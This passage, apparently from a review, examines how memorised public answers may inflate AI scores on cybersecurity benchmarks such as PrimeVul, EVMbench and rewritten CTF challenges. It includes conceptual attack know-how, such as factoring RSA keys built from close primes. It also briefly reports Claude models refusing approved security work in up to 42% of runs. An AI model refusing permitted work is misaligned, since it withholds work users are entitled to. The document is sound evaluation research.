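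Refusals also complicate comparisons between old and new models. Claude Opus 4.8 refused to continue in 25.0% of its runs and the newer Opus 5 in 42.4%, even though Anthropic had approved both for security work. If a newer model refuses more often, its score can fall even when it is more capable. An evaluator using an older model as a control would need to account for refusals before attributing a difference in scores to exposure.

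### Exposure facts

| Fact | KernelCTF flaws used by Pu and colleagues | KEX-bench | PentestEval | MobileCybench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Linux flaws from Google's reward programme | 20 Linux and 20 Windows CVEs | Public incident reports and existing vulnerable systems | 13 open-source Android applications |
| Year published | 2026, using flaws from 2023 to 2025 | 2026, using CVEs numbered from 2021 to 2025 | 2025 | 2026 |
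| Full solution public | For many flaws, after a grace period | Possibly for many; all the flaws are public | Sources are public; the team had not published the expert answers before testing | Not for the 23 new flaws at the time of testing; one older CVE was public |
| Answer is a fixed string | No, the kernel must crash | No, each run has new target values | No, scoring uses expert answers and the effects of attacks | No, probes check for forbidden changes |
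| Guards against exposure | No internet access; comparison by cutoff | New targets for each run; no web search | Customised systems; relevant details supplied to every model | Hidden probes; attacks withheld from release; restricted network when agents lacked source code |

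## Finding and rating flaws already described in public reports

Some tests give a model source code or an advisory and ask it to name the flaw, point to the faulty function or rate the severity. Public records often contain this information, so a model that remembers the report may already have the complete answer, whereas an agent that remembers a CVE's proof of concept still has to make the attack work. In 2025, researchers found that five models scored about 20 points lower on one company's private code than on public projects. A 2026 benchmark compared CVEs by date, and most models did slightly better on those published after their training cutoffs. The private code may have been harder and the newer CVEs easier, so neither result shows how much memory affected the scores.

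### How a fix becomes a label

Dataset makers usually start with a CVE and follow its links to the commit (the recorded code change) that fixed the flaw. They then label the old version of every function changed in that commit as vulnerable and the new version as safe. They rarely have experts read every function.

Suppose the fix for PhotoShelf, the invented photo gallery, adds a file name check to the function `send_picture`. The old version of `send_picture` enters the dataset as vulnerable and the new version as safe. If the same commit also renames a variable in `show_thumbnail`, the old `show_thumbnail` is labeled vulnerable too, although nothing was wrong with it.

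Such errors are common. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared the accuracy of these labels across datasets in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, using their own manual checks and those of an earlier team. Only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, a popular collection of C and C++ code, were actually vulnerable. DiverseVul had the most accurate labels of the four large automatically labelled sets, at 60%. As with the faulty reference commands in InterCode's Bash tasks, a model can score higher by recalling a wrong label than by analysing the code correctly.

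### The same function in training and test data

Researchers use vulnerability datasets both to train detectors and to test them, so copies of training functions can contaminate the test data. Ding and colleagues found that, ignoring differences in spacing, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in CVEfixes also appeared in the training data, compared with 12.7% in BigVul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in CodeXGLUE.

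Some copies arise because two commits fix the same CVE and the dataset collects the function from both. Others remain because a simple duplicate filter treats two functions as different if one has an extra space. This is the main reason DiverseVul still had duplicates after an attempt to remove them.

A random split also separates functions that are closely related but not identical. Developers often fix the same mistake in several functions at once, and some of these may be in the training data and the rest in the test set. The fixed version of `send_picture` may be in the training data while the older, vulnerable version is in the test set. In real use, a detector can learn only from past fixes.

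Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to avoid these problems. They merged four existing datasets and removed duplicates after stripping out spaces and line breaks. They labeled a function vulnerable only if no other function was changed in the commit, or if the official CVE description pointed to it. In manual checks, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were correct. The team then sorted the functions by commit date, used the oldest 80% for training and the newest 10% for testing, and kept functions from the same commit together.

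Scores fell sharply. The team measured them with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of reported flaws that are real) and recall *R* (the share of real flaws that the model reports):

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

| Training data for StarCoder2 | Test data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.26% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.09% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05% |

Exact copies account for little of this drop. If a model found 60% of BigVul's vulnerable test functions, including all of the 12.7% that had a copy in the training data, it would still have found 54% of the rest.

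The labels and the share of vulnerable code probably matter more than contamination. A model trained on BigVul has learned from many wrong labels, and repeating those errors earns no credit on PrimeVul. Vulnerable functions also make up only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test set, so even a low rate of false alarms can outnumber the correct reports. A program that flagged every function would score 5.2%. StarCoder2 scored even lower after training on BigVul because it flagged almost nothing. The fall from 68% therefore shows how much BigVul inflated the score, but it can't be attributed to contamination alone.

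PrimeVul also has a paired test, in which the model must correctly label both the vulnerable version of a function and the fixed one. This guards against one kind of memorisation, because a model that only recognises a function from a CVE will tend to call both versions vulnerable and so fail the test. StarCoder2 got 2.3% of the pairs right after training on PrimeVul, and GPT-4 did no better than guessing even when it reasoned step by step.

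Those results describe models from 2024 or earlier. *VulInstruct* (2025), which presents a newer detection system, uses 838 functions from the paired test and still calls the test particularly challenging for the best language models of the time, but this was before the much stronger models of 2026.

VulInstruct uses only example flaws that predate PrimeVul's test period, but this precaution doesn't cover the language model it runs on. PrimeVul has been public, labels included, since March 2024, so a model with a later training cutoff may have trained on the whole test set.

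### JavaVulBench: a separate date for each model

Models have different training cutoffs, so a single split by date can't suit all of them. *JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) splits its test set separately for each model. It counts an item as risky if its CVE was published by the model's cutoff, and as clean if it was published later.

Szolnoki and Antal's July 2026 benchmark contains 30,637 Java methods linked to 1,740 CVEs from 2015 to 2025. As in PrimeVul, the labels come from the commits that fixed the vulnerabilities. Szolnoki and Antal filtered out commits that changed only tests or formatting, and added methods from the same and other projects as examples of safe code.

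The scores of small models fine-tuned on the data depended heavily on how it was split. UniXcoder had an F1 of 0.446 with a random split, 0.298 when the test projects were absent from the training data, and 0.171 when the test CVEs were newer than the training ones. The lower scores could reflect fewer near-copies of training examples in the test set, or less familiar code. JavaVulBench also includes a split meant to remove near-duplicates, but it is currently equivalent to the random split, so it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

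The test by model cutoff used the split with newer CVEs, which has 12,139 test methods. The table gives results for the four strongest large models.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Risky methods | Clean methods | F1, all | F1, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 1,516 | 10,623 | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 3,880 | 8,259 | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | July 2024 | 5,299 | 6,840 | 0.302 | 0.286 |
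| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 7,194 | 4,945 | 0.444 | 0.480 |

Szolnoki and Antal calculated F1 on a sample of only 200 methods to save money. They don't say how many methods in it were clean. If the sample has the same mix of dates as the full test set, the clean scores are based on about 175 methods for GPT-4o, 136 for GPT-4.1-mini, 113 for DeepSeek-v3 and 81 for Claude Sonnet 4.

Three of the four models did slightly better on the clean methods. Szolnoki and Antal write that all four did, but their figures show that DeepSeek-v3 did slightly worse. They suggest that the risky CVEs are more difficult, rather than easier to remember. If so, that difficulty could hide a benefit from memory.

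Chance could also explain the observed difference of 0.036. About 17% of the whole collection is vulnerable. At that rate, Claude Sonnet 4's clean score would depend on about 14 vulnerable methods, and finding one more of them would raise its F1 by roughly 0.05.

GPT-4o has an earlier cutoff than Claude Sonnet 4, which would allow a difference-in-differences comparison. In the full test set, 5,678 methods have CVEs published between the two cutoffs, and 4,945 have CVEs published after both. But the 200-method sample probably contains about 94 methods from the first group and 81 from the second, so the comparison would detect only a large effect.

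Even the clean methods may have appeared in training data, because JavaVulBench dates each flaw by its CVE and the vulnerable code may have been public for years before the CVE.

### Public projects and one private product

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and the software company CQSE avoided the problem of dates by testing models on code that had never been public. *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, by Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, compares 100 flaws from public Java projects with 35 from Teamscale, CQSE's commercial product, which has more than 1.7 million lines of code. Teamscale's security flaws have no CVE entries.

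For each flaw, the team gave the model the pre-fix version of every file that the fix changed. The model had to list the methods involved in any vulnerability it found. It got credit for finding the flaw if at least one listed method was part of the real fix. Each unrelated vulnerability it reported counted as a false alarm.

The table gives F1 scores, with the number of flaws in brackets. The last two columns split the public flaws by CVE year.

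| Model | Public projects (100) | Teamscale (35) | Public, before 2023 (81) | Public, from 2023 (19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| o3-mini | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

All five models did worse on Teamscale, where average precision fell from 56% to 34%. The fall in precision was statistically significant for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. The overall pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but differences between the two sets other than exposure could have contributed to it.

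Dozono and colleagues acknowledge that Teamscale could be an outlier, because one team wrote it in a fairly consistent style and its flaws may be unusually complex. Scores on a second closed product might have been quite different.

The team sorted the flaws into access control and injection, where an attacker's input ends up running as code or commands. Teamscale also had a larger share of access-control flaws, with 25 of its 35 compared with 46 of the 100 public ones. Every model did better on access control than on injection in the public projects, so this difference should have helped on Teamscale and doesn't explain the drop.

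The access-control category is a bigger concern because the two sets may contain different kinds of flaws. All 46 public examples are path traversal flaws like PhotoShelf's, in which an attacker uses a file name to reach a forbidden folder, and these often follow a recognisable pattern. Teamscale's access-control flaws are classified less precisely and may include missing permission checks, which are hard to spot without knowing who should have access. GPT-4o's F1 in this category fell from 0.80 on the public examples to 0.45 on Teamscale's. Its F1 on injection flaws rose from 0.63 to 0.67, though Teamscale had only ten of them.

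The comparison by year was meant as a second test of exposure, using only public projects. All five models had a lower F1 on the newer flaws, but only GPT-4o and o3-mini showed a statistically significant drop on any measure. The lowest of the 15 *p*-values was 0.029, which would not be significant after a standard correction for that many tests. Dozono and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

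The dividing line also doesn't match the models' training cutoffs. All but one of the 19 newer CVEs appear to date from 2023, and the other is from 2024. The models' earliest cutoff is October 2023, and the two Claude models have cutoffs in April and October 2024. Many of the supposedly unseen CVEs could therefore have been in the training data of all five models.

The comparison with Teamscale is stronger evidence that scores on public projects may not carry over to private code. The models may have done better on the public projects because they had trained on other parts of the same code, or on many similar projects, so the comparison doesn't show that they remembered particular CVEs. A company choosing a tool for its own code would want to know about the gap whatever its cause.

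### Recalling a severity rating

In some tests, the model reads a CVE's description instead of code and must predict the flaw's severity and type of weakness. For years, analysts at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, added both to nearly every CVE, so the description and the answers are in the same public record.

Severity ratings use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Version 3.1 uses eight components to describe a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs an account and how far the attack compromises confidential data. These components form a vector, which a formula converts into a score from 0 to 10. PhotoShelf's flaw would score 7.5, or "high", because anyone on the network can read private files but can't change them. Its weakness class would be CWE-22, the code for path traversal in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list.

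A model that has memorised this vector could calculate the score and severity without analysing the description. But a model that wasn't trained on the record could also answer correctly, because similar descriptions usually get similar ratings. As with common shell commands, a correct answer alone doesn't show whether the model memorised the record or generalised from similar ones.

Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, trained models on CVEs from 2022 and 2023 and tested them on 36,325 from 2024. They object to a random split because many descriptions are near-duplicates. The same vulnerability may appear in different packages, with almost identical descriptions published weeks or months apart. A random split can put one of these descriptions in the training data and another in the test set, so a model can copy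 the rating from the training data.

In their October 2026 paper, Dixit and colleagues cite an earlier system, VLAI, that reached over 82% accuracy in rating severity with a random split. VLAI's training data included CVEs from 2024, which Dixit and colleagues use only for testing. Their own best model reached 69.9%. Because the two systems also used different models and amounts of data, the 12-point difference isn't a measure of leakage.

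| System | Severity | Weakness class | Exact vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 67.1% | 67.2% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini after fine-tuning | 69.9% | 70.9% | 48.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini before fine-tuning (2,000 CVEs) | 20.8% | 25.7% | 2.4% |

Splitting by year controls what the researchers used for fine-tuning, but not what Phi-3.5-mini learned before that. The results suggest that this earlier exposure mattered little. Before fine-tuning, the model gave the exact vector for only 2.4% of CVEs, so it could not readily recall most records, though it might have recalled more with a different prompt.

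The simple word-frequency method is also a useful control because it was trained only on the 2022 and 2023 records, so it had no exposure to the 2024 ratings. It came within five points of the fine-tuned model on every measure. If the fine-tuned model would still have matched or beaten the simple method without such exposure, then exposure explains at most its small lead.

The split doesn't remove every near-duplicate, since a description from December 2023 may closely match one from January 2024. But analysts rating a new CVE can also consult last year's records, so it is fair for a model to use them in a test of future performance.

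Ratings that don't follow from the description would be a better test of memorisation. The description of one 2024 CVE mentions unauthorised access to files and a limited information leak in an NVIDIA driver. The NVD classes the flaw as an out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads memory outside the permitted area, but the description doesn't mention this. The fine-tuned model called it exposure of sensitive information, which is a reasonable reading of the text. A model that consistently matched the NVD in such cases would probably have seen the records or other reports of the same flaws.

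Fresh test cases will be harder to obtain because, since 15 April 2026, NIST has added ratings only to CVEs it considers high priority. This makes automatic rating more useful, but it leaves fewer official ratings for checking new models, and those ratings no longer cover a typical range of flaws.

### The dispute over EVMbench

Public audit reports raise similar problems for benchmarks on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that can hold and transfer money. In February 2026, OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, with help from the security firm OtterSec. It tests whether agents can find, fix and exploit serious flaws in smart contracts. Most of its tasks come from Code4rena, which runs contests where auditors look for flaws.

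In the detection test, an agent reads a project's code and writes a report, and a language model then checks how many of the human auditors' findings the report includes. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, the set had 120 flaws from 40 audits at launch. Claude Opus 4.6 found 45.6% of them, the highest share, while GPT-5.3-Codex led the exploitation test with 72%. A later copy of OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) gives 117 flaws and an exploitation score of 71.0%, without explaining the change.

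On 2 March, OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, published two objections to the benchmark. One was that the models had probably trained on the audit reports used to build it. The tasks come mainly from public audits in 2024 and 2025, and OpenZeppelin gives cutoff dates of May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. The benchmark blocks web access, which stops models from looking up the reports but not from recalling them from training.

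The overlap shows that the models could have learned the answers, but not that they remembered them. OpenZeppelin concedes that exposure would not necessarily let a model identify a flaw at once. Claude Opus 4.6 missed more than half of the flaws, so it can't have recalled most of the reports in full. OpenZeppelin doesn't report a recall test, such as asking a model for a project's audit findings without supplying the code.

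OpenZeppelin also objected that at least four of the listed flaws don't exist. Its researchers examined only audits dated after August 2025, to reduce the risk of memorization. The four disputed flaws all concern Tempo, a payments blockchain whose security reviews supplied some of the tasks. One supposedly lets an attacker drain deposits by making a subtraction go below zero, which the program would treat as a huge number. But the contract uses a version of the Solidity programming language that cancels the transaction when this happens. Another supposedly lets an attacker cancel an order twice and collect two refunds. OpenZeppelin points out that the first cancellation erases the order's owner, so the second fails a check.

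These errors would complicate any attempt to measure contamination by comparing old and new tasks. An agent loses credit when it correctly leaves out a flaw that doesn't exist. Because the disputed findings are in the newest tasks, they would lower scores on the tasks that models are least likely to have seen. The gap in scores between old and new tasks could look like evidence of memorization even if the agents had memorized nothing.

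Neither OpenAI nor Paradigm appears to have publicly answered either objection. In its announcement, OpenAI said it had used Paradigm's expertise and automated agents to check the tasks. It also described the flaws as historical and publicly documented, but didn't list training contamination among the limitations.

### New incidents as a check on EVMbench

In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), of Zhejiang University and the security firm BlockSec, tested the concern about dates with newer material. They estimate that about 36 of the 40 audited projects predate August 2025. They added 22 real attacks that took place after mid-February 2026, when every model in the test had already been released. Release dates are safer than stated cutoffs because a model can't have trained on events that came after its release.

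The best detection rate was 65% on the new incidents, compared with 47.5% on EVMbench when Peng and colleagues reran it with more combinations of models and tools. If memory had greatly inflated the original scores, the agents should have found fewer of the new flaws.

That doesn't rule out contamination, because the tasks were different. Each new incident involves one flaw that caused a confirmed financial loss, whereas an EVMbench project often contains several flaws, some of which may never have been exploited. The sample is also small. The detection test probably left out two of the 22 incidents, because a rate of 65% matches 13 successes out of 20 but no whole number out of 22. With 20 incidents, the approximate 95% interval is 44% to 86%, which includes the score on the old tasks.

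In the exploitation tests, by contrast, five agent configurations attempted all 22 new incidents and failed every time, while the best exploitation score at EVMbench's launch was 72.2%. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their test was stricter than EVMbench's, because agents had to gather information from a copy of the live blockchain, obtain the necessary tokens and make a profit. The failures therefore show that the high score didn't carry over to more realistic attacks, but they don't show that memorization produced it.

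In an experiment from the EVMbench paper, cited by Peng and colleagues, an agent's exploitation score rose from 65.2% to 95.7% when people gave it hints about the flaw. Remembering an audit report might also help, since the report could contain similar information, but probably less than a hint in the prompt.

Future models may have an even better opportunity to learn the answers, because OpenAI has released the tasks, each with an "answer key" that the makers used to check that the task was solvable (Yukseloglu, 2026, *EVMbench*). The benchmark's scripts and hints contain a canary string, but the original audit reports don't.

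### Exposure facts

| Fact | PrimeVul | JavaVulBench | Munich study | CVE ratings used by Dixit and colleagues | EVMbench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | CVE-linked fixes in four earlier datasets | Fixes for 1,740 Java CVEs | 100 flaws in public projects and 35 in Teamscale | National Vulnerability Database | Mostly Code4rena contests, plus reviews of Tempo |
| Year published | 2024 | 2026, using CVEs from 2015 to 2025 | 2025 | 2026, using CVEs from 2022 to 2024 | 2026, using audits mainly from 2024 and 2025 |
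| Full solution public | Yes | Yes | Yes for the public projects, no for Teamscale | Yes | Yes for the contest findings; each task also has an answer key |
| Answer is a fixed string | Yes, a label of vulnerable or safe | Yes, a label of vulnerable or safe | No, naming one of the repaired methods is enough | Yes, fixed ratings and classes | No, another model compares reports in the detection test |
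| Guards against exposure | Duplicates removed; split by date | Several splits; separate results by model cutoff | Teamscale data not published | Training only on earlier CVEs | No internet access; canary string in scripts and hints |

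## Public challenges rewritten so that a remembered answer fails

Nobody can reliably withdraw an audit report or CTF writeup once it is online, but testers can change the challenge so that the published answer no longer works. They try to keep the flaw and the difficulty while altering whatever a model could have memorised. In a 2026 experiment on 16 public CTF challenges, changing names in the code barely affected success rates (97.3%, compared with 98.0% for the originals), while heavy scrambling cut them to below 30%. Almost all the failures in the experiment came from agents running out of budget, so the fall may not show that they had relied on memorised answers.

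### One challenge changed in five ways

In an invented challenge called Close Neighbours, contestants get a short Python program and a flag it encrypted with RSA, a common encryption method. An RSA public key contains an exponent and a number *n*, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can calculate the private key. The program mistakenly uses consecutive primes, so both are close to the square root of *n*. In a miniature version, *n* is 10,403 and its square root is about 102, so trying nearby numbers gives 101 × 103. If the public exponent is 7, a private key of 8,743 decrypts the flag.

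The table makes five changes, each added to the ones before.

| Change | In Close Neighbours | Memory that no longer works | Memory that still helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New flag | The program encrypts a different flag with the same primes | The flag | The primes, the private key and the method |
| New names and story | The challenge becomes Green Envelope, and `p` and `q` become `lamp` and `river` | Recognising the challenge by its wording | The same, if the model recognises *n* or the code |
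| Restructured code | The program finds its second prime in a separate function, among loops that never run | Recognising the code by its layout | The same, if the model recognises *n* |
| New parameters | The primes are 107 and 109, so *n* is 11,663 and the key is 3271 | The primes and the private key | The method |
| Template | A generator writes a new version each time and chooses the weakness, such as close primes or two keys that share a prime | The solution to any single version | A method for each weakness in the generator |

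Changing only the flag does little, because a model that has memorized the primes 101 and 103 can decrypt the new one immediately. Searching for factors near the square root of the modulus still works after the first four changes, and on some versions from the template.

*Automatic Problem Generation for Capture-the-Flag Competitions* gives two reasons for picoCTF's generated versions. They help catch copied flags, and their small variations let players practise until they can repeat the idea behind a solution, since students were meant to remember the method. ICARUS, a 2025 system cited in *Capture the Flags*, adds randomisation to InterCode-CTF.

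### New names and descriptions

Benkraouda and colleagues renamed and paraphrased challenges without changing the compiled programs or the flags. They drew on 27 picoCTF and 61 NYU CTF Bench challenges and tested three models. The largest drop was 30 points, for GPT-5 on the renamed NYU challenges. GPT-5 lost 25 points after paraphrasing, while a Codex model lost 18.8 after renaming and 12.5 after paraphrasing. These drops are consistent with GPT-5 losing six of 20 challenges after renaming and five after paraphrasing, and Codex losing three and two of 16.

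Losses of this size can occur without any rewriting. The stronger model in Pu and colleagues' kernel study lost 11 of its 56 successes (20%) when it was rerun on the same flaws. At that rate, GPT-5 would lose at least six of 20 challenges in about one rerun in five. The models and tasks were different, so this is only a rough guide.

Renaming can also remove a legitimate clue. The title Close Neighbours hints at the relationship between the primes, but Green Envelope doesn't, so even someone who had never seen the challenge might find the renamed version harder.

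*When Names Disappear* (2025) better tests whether names trigger memory, although it uses general programming tasks instead of security challenges. The researchers gave known programs new inputs that changed the correct output, then counted how often a model predicted the old output. Models occasionally did so with the original code, most clearly GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Obscuring the names made this much rarer and often stopped it. Harder code could explain more wrong answers, but not why a model would give the old output.

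Replacing the flags, the control missing from Palisade's check on InterCode-CTF, would apply the same idea to CTFs.

### Sixteen challenges in 24 versions

*Capture the Flags* introduces Evolve-CTF, a tool that rewrites Python programs without changing what they do, and applies it to two Cybench challenges and 14 from InterCode-CTF. This produced 24 versions of each challenge, including the original. Each challenge's original solution was run on the new versions to check that they remained solvable. Thirteen configurations of nine models then attempted every version five times, so each success rate below covers 1,040 attempts across the 16 challenges.

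| Change to the code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added loops that never run | 88.5% |
| Added loops, conditions, functions and comments | 64.0% |
| The same additions plus new names | 55.7% |
| Any version processed with PyObfuscator | 22.9–28.8% |

PyObfuscator replaces names, encrypts pieces of text and compresses the program. Its effect was greater than the table shows, because agents could solve three of the 16 challenges by running the supplied program without reading its code. If agents always solved those three, they succeeded in only about 5% to 12% of attempts on the other 13.

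Judging from the logs, the changes seem mainly to have made the work longer. Across all versions, 97.9% of failed attempts hit the limit of 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and only 1.1% ended after three wrong flags. Agents made 4,440 tool calls on the original challenges and 8,776 on those with all four kinds of added code, as they searched for the relevant lines. In two DeepSeek attempts at the same obfuscated challenge, the model identified the compression and wrote a script to reverse it. In one attempt the script worked and the model soon found the flag, but in the other the script had a syntax error, and fixing it used up too many of the available tokens.

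The low scores on obfuscated code are also evidence against flag recall. The rewritten programs behave like the originals, so the flags stay the same, and a model that had memorised a flag could have submitted it without reading the code. Models did this in at most a small share of attempts on the 13 harder challenges, although an agent might not submit a remembered flag it can't confirm.

The nearly unchanged score after renaming shows that the models didn't depend on the original names in the code. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of memory, because the task descriptions stayed the same and could still have helped a model recognise a challenge. Benkraouda and colleagues changed the descriptions but not the programs. Neither study changed the description, the code and the flag together.

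Most of the challenges were also very easy for these models, so memory had few failures to rescue.

### Rewritten code in flaw-finding tests

Flaw-finding tests usually have no flag to replace, so testers alter the code and check whether the model's answer changes. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight open models on 19 coding datasets, including CVEfixes, a collection of vulnerability fixes. They made increasingly strong changes to each input, all small enough that a person would ignore them. If *m*ⱼ is the model's average performance at level *j*, then

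sensitivity = the largest value of *m*ⱼ − *m*ⱼ₊₁.

Sensitivity is the biggest drop from one level to the next. The idea is that slight changes disrupt recall of memorised text suddenly, while performance based on understanding declines gradually.

StarCoder's sensitivity reached 0.8 on some datasets, such as APPS, a set of programming problems in its training data. Under this method, memorised material should produce high sensitivity, but Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity can also be high because a model lacks the knowledge to handle the altered version.

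On CVEfixes, sensitivity stayed below 0.1 for every model, which the paper presents as a sign that the models may be generalising. But a model that gives the same poor answer to every version of the code also has a sensitivity near zero. Weak detection is a serious alternative explanation, since GPT-4 did no better than guessing on PrimeVul's paired test. Low sensitivity is stronger evidence against memorisation when the model also scores well on the original code.

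Heavier changes don't always lower scores. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) groups obfuscation methods by whether they alter a program's layout, its data or the order in which it runs. According to *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), that study found obfuscation usually made detection worse but sometimes improved it. Preventing a model from using a remembered answer can't easily explain an improvement, so rewriting must affect scores in other ways too.

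The choice of new names also matters. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* tested deliberately wrong names in a case study of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model could correctly describe what the code did and still repeat the wrong name in the same response. A tester who wants to remove a memory cue should therefore use neutral names, because misleading ones add a new obstacle.

### Challenges generated from a template

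Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, present Random-Crypto, a generator with 50 types of challenge, ranging from shifting letters in the alphabet to exploiting badly chosen RSA primes. The generator selects a type, draws new parameters and encrypts a random flag, and a language model writes a short accompanying story. They made 5,000 challenges for training and another 50, which they checked by hand, for testing.

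Five models each had eight attempts at every test challenge. With a Python tool and no hints, o3 solved 92% at least once, GPT-4.1 solved 34%, and three Llama models solved between 10% and 18%. Because the flags are random, the models can't have recalled them. But these challenges have no published originals to compare with, so the scores don't show how much memory helps on public challenges.

The team then used reinforcement learning to train the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, on easy challenges from the same generator. When trained without hints, it solved 88% of the easy test challenges within eight attempts. The paper's tables imply a gain of 78 points from a starting score of 10%, but its introduction gives the starting score as 35%. The 10% matches the model's score on all 50 test challenges, including the hard ones. If 35% was its score on the easy ones, the gain was 53 points.

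Some of the improvement came from better use of the test software. The share of answers in the required format rose from about 40% to nearly 80% during training. The gain still suggests that a model can apply what it learns from earlier versions of a challenge to versions with new parameters and flags.

Much less of the improvement carried over to other challenges. On a set of 120 from picoCTF, this model's score rose by one point to 8%, while a version trained with hints gained 11 points to reach 18%. Most of the 120 challenges included files that the agent couldn't process efficiently, which limited the possible gain.

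Muzsai and colleagues have published the dataset and their training code, so other developers can train models on the same types of challenge, much as CTF-Dojo's models were trained on old competitions. A generator can produce endless versions of a challenge, but only with the weaknesses its makers programmed. *AICrypto* (2025) instead uses 150 expert-reviewed cryptography challenges from established competitions such as Plaid CTF and DiceCTF. Competition authors can invent new kinds of problem, but the ones in *AICrypto* were already public.

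### Testing whether a drop comes from memory

Repeated runs can show how much of a drop in score is due to chance. Determining whether the rest occurs because a remembered answer no longer works or because the rewritten challenge is harder requires a control with no memory of the original. This could be people who haven't seen the challenge, a capable model with a training cutoff before its publication, or unpublished challenges rewritten in the same way.

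Suppose rewriting lowers a model's success rate from 80% to 50% on public challenges and from 60% to 38% on unpublished ones. The drops are 30 and 22 points, and memory explains the 8-point difference if added difficulty removes the same number of points from both groups. But both rates fell to about 63% of their original values, so memory explains none of the difference if added difficulty removes a fixed share of successes. Using public and unpublished challenges of similar difficulty would make the comparison depend less on which assumption is right.

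Neither study of rewritten CTF challenges had any of these controls. The Evolve-CTF experiment ran each version five times, which reduces the effect of chance but doesn't separate memory from difficulty. Benkraouda and colleagues ran each altered challenge only once. Random-Crypto avoids public flags but has no original versions, so it can't measure a drop.

Outside CTFs, *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compared people and models on obfuscated code and found that they failed in similar ways. For example, misleading names could confuse both. If the participants hadn't seen the code before, their mistakes can't come from failing to recall it, so difficulty reading the code becomes a more plausible cause of the models' mistakes too. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) reduced the risk of recall by using recently created Java projects to test whether models could recover meaningful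 names.

Evolve-CTF could provide the missing control with little extra work. Organisers of a live competition could use it to rewrite their own Python challenges before publishing any solutions, and run their solution scripts to check that each version still works. Testers could then compare the drop in performance on these rewritten challenges with the drop on old ones.

Stable scores are evidence that a model doesn't rely on the text that changed, provided the original score was high enough to fall and low enough for memory to have mattered. The model may still be using a remembered method. To defeat that method in Close Neighbours, the rewrite has to change the flaw, for example by using primes that are far apart but sharing one of them between two keys. Searching near the square root would then fail, and the solver would have to find the common factor. But the new challenge may be easier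 or harder than the original. Benkraouda and colleagues cite earlier work on this trade-off, in which heavier rewriting protects better against memory but distorts the task.

### Exposure facts

| Fact | Challenges altered by Benkraouda and colleagues | Evolve-CTF | Random-Crypto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | 27 picoCTF and 61 NYU CTF Bench challenges | 14 InterCode-CTF and two Cybench challenges | Generator with 50 types of cryptography challenge |
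| Year published | 2026, using older challenges | 2026, using older challenges | 2025 |
| Full solution public | Yes, for many of the originals | Yes, for the originals | The types of weakness are well known; the team published the dataset |
| Answer is a fixed string | Yes, the original flag | Yes, the original flag | Yes, a random flag for each challenge |
| Guards against exposure | New names and descriptions | New names, added code and obfuscation | New parameters, flags and stories |

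## Private suites and targets with no published answer

A model that learned the method for solving a public challenge can still use it on a rewritten version. To avoid this, evaluators can write new tasks and keep them secret, or give agents real systems in which nobody has planted or reported a flaw. Either design makes a model less likely to know the answer, but a lower score on a secret test doesn't prove that a public one was contaminated. Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% in Anthropic's Cybench tests and 68.6% on expert-level tasks that the UK's AISI has not released, but only 17.5% on ExploitGym, a benchmark built on known flaws.

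### What each suite keeps secret

Some "private" suites include public tasks. CAISI uses a version of CVE-Bench that combines some of the public tasks with private ones. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes the public benchmark as 40 critical flaws in web applications. An agent passes by achieving any of eight results, such as creating a file on the server or making the site stop responding. CAISI's private tasks apparently use known vulnerabilities too, since it describes the whole benchmark as a test of exploiting them. If so, derivative contamination remains possible.

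AISI describes its tasks by skill and difficulty in its reports but doesn't release them. It doesn't say there that it wrote every task itself, and it has also used public challenge sets. The harder tasks are more likely to be new because, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI built them with two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular.

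Security companies also run their own leaderboards. BB Arena has 100 web labs, which are small vulnerable sites for agents to attack. The operator built them from its own security research and says that models can't have trained on them. Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* includes 29 tasks from the public site websec.fr and 23 from Wiz's own CTF challenges, so its single overall score covers tasks with very different exposure.

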